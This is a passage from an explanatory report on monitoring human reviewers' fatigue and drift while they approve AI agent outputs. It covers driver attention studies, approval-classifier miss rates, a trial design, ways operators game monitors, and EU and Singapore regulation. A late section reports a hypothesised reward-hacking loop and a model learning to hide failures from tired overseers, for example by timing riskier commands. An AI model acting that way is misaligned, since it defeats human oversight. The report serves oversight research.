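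These results overstate how well the method would work outside the experiment. Srinivasan and Thomason compared moments of high trust, but the help they gave participants could change which moments counted as high-trust. If an explanation prevents a wrong answer, the participant may then rate her trust differently, so her next decision may no longer be included. The improvements were mostly smaller across all decisions where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, whereas the developer may not discover for days that an approved change was wrong.

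The developer also wouldn't rate her trust 120 times in a morning. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate the ratings from the interaction history, but their best estimates correlated with the real ones at only 0.51. Their best detector of high trust performed about as well as one that finds half of the high-trust moments and is wrong in half of its alarms. Most of their methods used only who had been right and how confident the AI was. Adding response times or records of which files the user opened might improve the estimates.

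| | Okamura and Yamada | Fukuchi and Yamada | Srinivasan and Thomason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Behaviour | Predicted reliance | Self-reported trust |
| Better than no help? | Written message only, on *d′* but not clearly on accuracy | No direct comparison | Yes |
| Better than constant help? | Not tested | About as good, with fewer cues | Mostly, for explanations; not tested for pauses |
| Better than random timing? | Not tested | Yes, when cues were few | Not tested |
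| Fewer wrong outputs accepted without more right ones rejected? | Not measured | Not measured | Yes, the total of both errors fell |
| Effect beyond one session? | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

### Attention reminders in cars

Partly automated cars provide much longer records of how people respond to reminders. These cars steer and keep their distance from other vehicles, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's system as at the start.

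Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month and had never used automated steering before. The car monitored attention by detecting small turning forces from the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it displayed an icon, a message and a flashing light. If the driver still did not respond, it added sounds, and finally it slowed down and disabled automated steering for the rest of the trip.

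The reminders reduced hands-off driving in the short term. On average, drivers had both hands off the wheel for 48 percent of the ten seconds before an initial reminder and 35 percent of the ten seconds after it. Over the month, however, the share of time they drove with no hands on the wheel around these reminders rose by 33 percentage points.

| Per 1,000 miles with automated steering | Week 1 | Week 4 |
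|---|---|---|
| Initial reminders | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings became unpleasant. They looked away more often and responded faster. Someone who tracked only the escalated warnings would have concluded that attention was improving.

The sensor was also a poor measure of attention. When Mueller and colleagues could see the driver's hands at an initial reminder, at least one hand was already on the wheel about half the time. The study had no group without reminders, so it can't show whether drivers would have paid even less attention without them. The fall in escalations is based on 72 events, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 cases in which the car disabled automated steering.

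A second study comes closer to comparing different reminders. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 29 people who each drove a Volvo for four weeks. They drove in groups, and the manufacturer updated the software between groups. In the two groups that drove before the reminders changed, people were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. In the group that drove afterwards, distraction did not increase, but people were distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout. The researchers could not attribute the difference to the update, partly because they had started recruiting people who drove more on highways.

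NC State's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) reports a simulator experiment in which participants received prompts about driving, prompts about everyday topics or no prompts. When participants could choose whether to do something else while driving, answering prompts about driving and receiving takeover notifications improved both their monitoring and their takeovers. When the researchers paid them to solve difficult anagrams, answering prompts had little effect. The developer's coding is also difficult and paid, so a reminder to check more carefully may not help her much unless it also reduces her other work.

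Drivers should always watch the road, but the right amount of checking depends on the request, so a monitor for AI use can't apply a fixed standard as a car's does. In both settings, though, people adapt to the signal that the software measures. If a monitor counts opened files, the developer may learn to open a file every few minutes without intending to defeat the monitor. An employer who judged the monitor by the number of opened files would then think it had worked, even if the developer was not checking any more carefully.

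### Breaks and rotation

A scheduled break is the simplest alternative to a detector. Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour's rest, and a break doesn't require recording anyone's behaviour. The main advantage of a detector is that operators can skip breaks they don't need.

The earlier example of drift on one morning in ten shows the size of that advantage. With a threshold of 3, the detector raises about 38 signals in 100 mornings. If every signal leads to a ten-minute break, the operator takes 38 breaks instead of 100, which saves about six minutes a morning. But each time her behaviour drifts, she misses about five checks before the signal comes. Increasing the threshold to 4.7 raises the saving to about eight and a half minutes a morning, but also raises the number of missed checks to about eight.

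A scheduled break may also come at the wrong time, since a rest at 10:30 may not prevent a lapse at 11:15. Scheduled breaks are still hard to improve on, because a saving of six minutes a morning has to justify using the monitor instead.

Rotation replaces the operator before her attention fades. It suits a queue of separate cases, such as X-ray images or short customer replies, where a new reviewer needs little background. It is a poor fit for the developer's work, because a colleague who took over at eleven would not know which folders the developer still needs. Rotation can also change the standard of review. If two reviewers differ as much as those who scored the job interview recordings, a handover could shift that standard more than fatigue would have.

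### Forced pauses and active involvement

Cognitive forcing can be triggered by the type of request instead of the person's behaviour. A ten-second pause before all 120 requests would take the developer 20 minutes a morning, and she would probably spend much of that time looking at something else. If only four of the requests were deletions, pausing before those would add 40 seconds and would include request 112 whether or not her behaviour had drifted.

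The evidence for such pauses comes from experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason in which participants always answered alone before they saw the AI's advice. Answering first is itself a common form of cognitive forcing, so the experiments measured the effect of adding a ten-second pause to it. The pause could work better or worse for people who haven't already formed their own answer.

Another approach keeps the operator involved in the work. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers whose cars let them steer a little while the automation is on are more inclined to take an active role. The study compares drivers of different cars, who may also differ in other ways. A coding agent could similarly ask the developer to name the folders it may delete instead of asking her to approve a command it has already written.

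### Better displays of agent actions

If checking takes less time, more checks are worth making. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make a web-browsing agent easier to review. Twelve people first used the agent's normal display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots, while the agent worked on several tasks at once. They found the display wordy and repetitive. In one task, calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong result.

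A second group of 12 people tried three shorter displays of finished tasks.

| Display | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's process | 39% | 92% |
| Summary with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The tasks differed between displays, so the percentages are only suggestive, but participants' explanations are consistent with them. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows that process clearly but can hide an error in carrying out one of the steps.

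Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the relevant step and screenshot. Another 12 people used both this interface and the original one, in balanced order. Participants who correctly identified a wrong output did so faster with the new interface, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Participants' overall accuracy hardly changed. When they accepted a wrong output, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in it than with the original interface.

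The interface may have caused the extra confidence because it marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted based on the agent's own reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick next to the error. Ticks based on independent tests might have been more helpful.

The study did not measure checking over a long session, and 12 people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. But it does show a practical problem for drift monitors, which is that review times may fall while people catch just as many errors if an employer introduces a better display mid-session. The monitor would then need a new baseline, as it does after a model update.

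### Fewer approval prompts

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue in Claude Code with an auto mode that replaces most of the user's approvals with automatic decisions. Anthropic reports that users accepted 93 percent of manual prompts, so it reasoned that most of these prompts did little to protect them.

Auto mode sorts the agent's actions by risk:

- It allows actions that only read or search files.
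- It allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later.
- It sends most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, to a second AI model that acts as a classifier and decides whether to block them.

The classifier first makes a quick check that errs towards blocking, and reasons at more length only about the actions this check flags. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

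In Anthropic's tests, the complete system blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. At that rate, it would wrongly block about one of the developer's requests every two mornings. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company. The 17 percent figure is much less certain because the sample is so small, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

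The classifier's figure is not comparable with the much worse one for the paid testers described earlier, who approved a clearly dangerous command 86 percent of the time. The testers had nothing at stake. Anthropic also collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so employees had caught some of these errors themselves. The company warns that auto mode should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

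Auto mode might not have stopped the agent from deleting the developer's folder. Deleting it takes a shell command, which the classifier would check, but if she had earlier asked the agent to "tidy up the project", the classifier would have to determine whether that request covered the folder. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

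Reducing prompts also removes the data that a drift monitor needs, so automatic approval and drift monitoring are to some extent rival solutions. A developer who makes two decisions in a morning instead of 120 gives a CUSUM almost no data. The employer could still monitor how she reviews the finished work, but that provides far fewer observations.

### A trial of the full chain

None of these studies starts with an operator's behaviour at the beginning of a session and ends with the errors she misses. A trial that did both could work as follows:

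1. The software records each operator's first 30 outputs as a baseline and runs the same detector for everyone, without showing them the result.
2. When the detector signals, the software decides at random whether to respond, for example with a short break.
3. In other sessions, it gives the same response at random moments, regardless of behaviour.
4. Researchers plant errors throughout and compare how many the operators catch. They also record how many good outputs the operators reject and how much time they spend.

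Randomising at the moment of the signal keeps the trial to a manageable size. Suppose operators catch 80 percent of planted errors on most mornings but only 60 percent on the one morning in ten when their checking drifts, and that the response restores the rate to 80 percent. If researchers assigned whole mornings to monitoring or no monitoring, the nine in ten mornings without drift would greatly dilute the effect. The table shows how many planted errors each group would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. It assumes that the detector finds all real drift and that responding to a false signal has no effect.

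| Design | Caught without a response | Caught with a response | Planted errors per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise whole mornings | 78% | 80% | About 6,500 |
| Randomise at the signal, threshold 3 | 75% | 80% | About 990 |
| Randomise at the signal, threshold 4.7 | 66% | 80% | About 160 |

The higher threshold helps because fewer of its signals are false. With two planted errors after each signal, the trial would need about 160 signals across both groups. Collecting them would take roughly 1,100 mornings, or 20 working days from each of 55 operators. Errors missed by the same person are probably related, so the real number would be higher. The sessions with randomly timed responses would add to that total.

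Those extra sessions would show whether the detector adds anything. Only one in ten randomly timed breaks would fall on a morning with drift. If random breaks still helped as much as breaks that followed a signal, the benefit would come from the interruption, and a timer could replace the monitor. For the same reason, the trial should include a group with a scheduled break and a permanent second confirmation for deletions.

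Experience with cars suggests running the trial for at least a month and comparing the first week with the last. Researchers could then switch off the responses for a week while still planting errors. If operators kept catching as many errors, the responses would have changed their habits, and the employer could use the monitor for occasional training. If their catch rate fell back within days, the employer would have to keep the monitor running.

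## Gaming, workplace surveillance and the law

If an employer runs a drift monitor for months, the operators will learn how it works. They may learn from the alerts, from colleagues, or from a notice the law requires the employer to give them. They can then produce the records the monitor looks for without checking the outputs.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. People usually state Goodhart's law more briefly, as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the law applies to the behavioural monitoring they propose.

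### Meeting the target without checking

Suppose the developer in the running example wants her last half-hour to look like her first. Review time is the easiest signal to fake. She can wait 25 seconds before each approval without reading the prompt, and she loses almost no working time because she can write her own code while she waits.

Her verification rate takes slightly more effort to game. To get from three checks to 16, she has to open 13 more files. Opening and closing a file takes perhaps two seconds, or 26 seconds for all 13, while actually checking each one for 25 seconds would take more than five minutes.

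She can restore her acceptance rate by rejecting three of the 20 requests at random. If two of the 20 are bad, she will still approve both about 72 percent of the time. The agent will also have to redo work that was fine. Her log would then match the baseline on all three signals, although she is checking no better than before.

An operator can also game a session-start baseline by checking less at the start. The second operator, who normally checks 60 percent of outputs, could check only 35 percent of her first 30 and continue at that rate all day. She would skip seven or eight of her usual checks in the baseline period alone, and the monitor would have no fall to detect. If alerts have unpleasant consequences, the monitor gives people a reason to check less when they are freshest. A minimum standard or a baseline that includes earlier sessions would limit this.

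The software could look for signs of faking, such as files that close after two seconds, but operators could then leave the files open longer. Planted errors are harder to game. Someone who rejects 15 percent of requests at random will catch only about 15 percent of the planted errors. To do much better without rejecting everything, she has to identify the bad requests.

### Drivers who defeat the sensor

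The drivers described earlier learned how long they could look away before the warnings escalated. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) cites research in which some users of Tesla's Autopilot went further and deliberately manipulated the steering wheel to feign attention. The car checks for small forces on the wheel, which a driver can apply without watching the road.

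Nordhoff's interviews with 103 Tesla users suggest why honest drivers might also be tempted to game the monitoring. Some said the system switched itself off because they had failed to monitor it, but others said this happened while they were supervising it. Some had also turned it off accidentally by applying the wrong amount of force to the wheel. A driver who is already watching the road learns from such mistakes that she has to pass the sensor's check as well.

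The interviews can't show how common any of this is, because Nordhoff recruited drivers through online forums and counted how often certain words appeared together in the transcripts, not how many drivers had each experience. But an operator who gets a drift alert after reading an output carefully would have a similar incentive. If most alerts are false, as they were in the example with a threshold of 3, she may reasonably decide to work around them.

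### Effects on performance and stress

Research on electronic monitoring at work gives little reason to expect that people will check AI outputs better when they are watched. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples totaling more than 23,000 participants and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring increased stress regardless of how employers did it, although workers had better attitudes when it was transparent and less invasive.

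Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found much the same in *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior*. Across 70 samples, monitoring correlated at 0.11 with stress and −0.01 with performance. The correlation with stress is small, and the near-zero average for performance could hide gains in some jobs and losses in others. Neither analysis is about people who check AI outputs, for whom good performance means catching errors.

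These results suggest that the trial outlined earlier needs another group, whose members know that nobody is recording their behaviour. The trial runs the detector for everyone and varies only the response, so any harm from being monitored would affect all its current groups equally, and comparing them would not reveal it. Researchers could still plant errors in the new group's work and count only the group's total catch rate.

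### The surveillance objection

In an OECD survey, over 70 percent of managers said their firms already used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff (cited in Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, *AI at Work*, 2025). A drift monitor would add an unusually detailed record, which could include every file a developer opened and how long they waited before each click. Over several months, this record might reveal an illness or a period of poor sleep. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could collect data to support oversight and then reuse it in performance evaluations.

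One safeguard is to keep the data on the operator's device. A CUSUM suits this because it needs only the baseline rates and the current value of the sum. The software can update the sum after each output and then delete the record of what the operator did. This offers less protection if the employer owns the computer and can change the software. Keeping the data there also prevents the employer from finding out whether a falling verification rate goes with more missed errors, since that takes pooled data from many people. A separate study with volunteers could answer that question without a permanent record of everyone.

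The software can also show alerts only to the operator. This protects her privacy and makes the measurement more reliable, since she has little reason to fake her behaviour if nobody else sees the result. But if she dismisses an alert, nobody else knows that she may have stopped checking. That is probably acceptable when the main risk is to her own folder, but not at an airport checkpoint, where a lapse could let a weapon through.

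Team-level reports give the employer some information without naming anyone, and they work well for detecting a change in the AI. But they protect privacy poorly in small teams. Suppose five people check 60 percent of outputs on average. One goes on holiday, and the average for the other four is 70 percent. If those four are checking as much as before, a manager can work out that the absent person checks 5 × 60 − 4 × 70 = 20 percent.

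An employer can promise not to use the data in appraisals, ideally in a written agreement with staff representatives. The promise will be hardest to keep after an expensive mistake, when managers or lawyers want to know who approved the output and how long that person spent checking it. Deleting the detailed records early is more reliable, because they will no longer be available when someone asks for them.

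### When tired approvals train the AI

An operator's approvals can also affect how the AI behaves in future. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by signals such as task completion and how often users disapprove. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop:

1. A tired operator approves quickly and accepts any explanation that reads fluently.
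2. The developer of the AI treats her approval as a sign of success.
3. Training then favours whatever wins such approvals, for example confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. The next operator finds the outputs harder to question and checks even less.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever work can be approved without being checked well. Mitchell and colleagues connect it to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its training measure without doing what its developers wanted. Here the human reviewer is the part of the measure that can be exploited.

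They also describe a more troubling possibility, that a model could learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to notice and then choose plans, explanations or timing that keep those failures hidden. In the developer's case, that might mean sending riskier commands shortly before noon. They cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures, but report no experiment in which approvals from tired people produced either effect.

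Mitchell and colleagues suggest that behavioural monitoring could flag low-quality approvals. A developer of AI systems could then give those approvals less weight in training. One way to set the weight is

weight of an approval = ln(share of good outputs approved / share of bad outputs approved)

The operator in the earlier worked case starts by approving 80 percent of good outputs and 20 percent of bad ones, so her approvals have a weight of ln(4), or 1.39. When she accepts a quarter of outputs unread, she approves 85 percent of the good ones and 40 percent of the bad ones, and the weight falls to 0.75. If she approves everything, the weight is zero, because her approval no longer carries any information.

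Her rejections, however, deserve the same weight after the change as before it. She is still four times as likely to reject a bad output as a good one, because she rejects only what she has read. That ratio would fall if she began rejecting outputs at random to satisfy a monitor.

Discounting approvals is an attractive use for a drift signal because false alarms do little harm. Each one wastes some training data but interrupts nobody. Late detection also matters less, since a developer can discount the approvals that preceded the signal. The main drawback is privacy, because the developer has to receive a weight with each approval, and the weights would reveal when the operator was probably not paying attention. Discounting also doesn't help with errors that persuade people who are fully alert.

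### What the EU's AI Act requires of oversight

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Most of its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and exam scoring. These duties would cover a recruiter who approves an AI system's ranking of job candidates, but probably not the developer's morning session, because Annex III doesn't list ordinary coding agents.

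Article 14 sets out the duties of the provider, the company that supplies the system. According to the text reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, high-risk systems need suitable interface tools that let people oversee them effectively during use. Paragraph 4, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias.

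A drift monitor could help a provider meet this duty, but an on-screen warning might be enough. Article 14 mentions automation bias but not fatigue or habituation, and it gives no method for measuring whether oversight is effective. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, warns that organisations and the people affected may wrongly assume that operators will always notice anomalies, and that this assumption can itself encourage overreliance.

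Article 26 applies to deployers of high-risk systems, including employers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system operates, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. An employer who gives a recruiter 400 rankings to approve in one morning would have trouble arguing that she has the necessary support, even without drift-monitoring data showing that she stopped reading them.

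### Could the monitor itself be high-risk?

Point 4(b) of Annex III, quoted in SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Compliance Guide*, also covers AI systems intended to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. In *AI recruitment*, the law firm Lewis Silkin expects the employment category to reach nearly all AI systems that make important decisions at work. The developer's monitor could therefore be high-risk even though the agent it helps her check is not.

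Whether the Act treats a monitor as an AI system depends on how the monitor works. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start) exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. There is a good case that a CUSUM with a fixed formula and a threshold chosen by an analyst falls outside the definition, but not that a neural network that has learned to predict overreliance from mouse movements does.

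A learned monitor's purpose also matters. One that sends reports to a manager closely fits the words "monitor and evaluate". If it alerts only the operator, the provider could argue that nobody is evaluating her. But if its signal automatically moves her to different work, as it might in a rotation scheme, the monitor would also be allocating tasks based on her behaviour.

Article 6(3) can exempt a system that detects deviations from earlier decision-making patterns, provided that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The recitals give the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern. A session monitor also detects deviations, but it is meant to change the operator's next decision while she is still working.

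Profiling is a bigger obstacle because Annex III systems that profile people are always high-risk. EU data-protection law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of someone's performance at work, reliability or behaviour, and comparing an operator with her own baseline comes close to that definition. The exception also doesn't apply when a system's output matters a great deal to someone. In a European Commission example, software that recommends jobseekers to employers doesn't qualify because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

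If the monitor is high-risk, Article 14 applies to it as well. Somebody would have to oversee its signals and remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The employer would also have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for Annex III systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

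### Fatigue is not an emotion

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. This affects how an employer may monitor attention. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Its recitals count states such as anger, sadness and satisfaction as emotions, but exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. They give the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

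An employer could therefore use blinks to estimate whether an operator is tired without breaking this ban, but could not use her face to estimate whether she is frustrated with the agent. Boredom and inattention are harder to classify, because the recitals don't list them as either emotions or physical states. The ban doesn't apply to a log of opened files, which contains no biometric data. It might apply to typing rhythm, because the Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics.

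### Data-protection duties

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, already applies to any drift monitor that processes data about an identifiable operator, including a simple CUSUM that falls outside the AI Act. *Recital 57* of the AI Act recognises that systems for monitoring workers may undermine their rights to data protection and privacy.

An employer needs a legal basis for the monitoring. Consent is usually a poor one because an employee can't easily refuse her employer. Most private employers would instead rely on their legitimate interests, which requires that the monitoring be necessary and that the operator's interests not outweigh the employer's. Necessity could be hard to show if a scheduled break or a second confirmation before deletions would protect the folder just as well. Better evidence that detectors work would therefore strengthen an employer's legal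 case.

The employer must also collect only the data the purpose requires, delete it when it is no longer needed, and tell operators what is recorded. Data collected to help operators stay attentive can't simply be reused for appraisal, so the law partly enforces the promise described above. Systematic monitoring of employees will usually require a data-protection impact assessment before it begins. Operators can ask for a copy of their data. National employment law may add conditions, such as the agreement of a works council.

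Privacy regulators also want some evidence of human review, which means keeping records. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations in *Human review* to log when a person overrides an AI decision and to plan tests with a stated sample size and target accuracy. An organisation can keep this log to audit AI decisions without recording how many seconds each reviewer spent on them.

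### Financial regulators and measured oversight

Financial regulators have come closer to treating reviewer fatigue as a distinct risk. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published draft guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. According to Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026), the draft expected human oversight to account for automation bias and decision fatigue, with documented interventions and review processes. A bank could use drift monitoring or shorter shifts to meet such an expectation.

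MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that the guidelines list human oversight among the controls that institutions should review regularly, in proportion to their risks. Institutions have until October 2027 to meet some of the expectations and until October 2028 to meet the rest. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

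In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, calls for more direct measurement of where human intervention catches serious problems or changes what an agent does, and where it only adds delay. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Costs like these give a bank a strong reason to find out which checks work, but also a reason to welcome evidence that it can remove some of them.

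*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider checking individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process instead. That person might still want to know when reviewers stop reading, but could learn more from auditing a sample of finished cases than from timing each reviewer's clicks.
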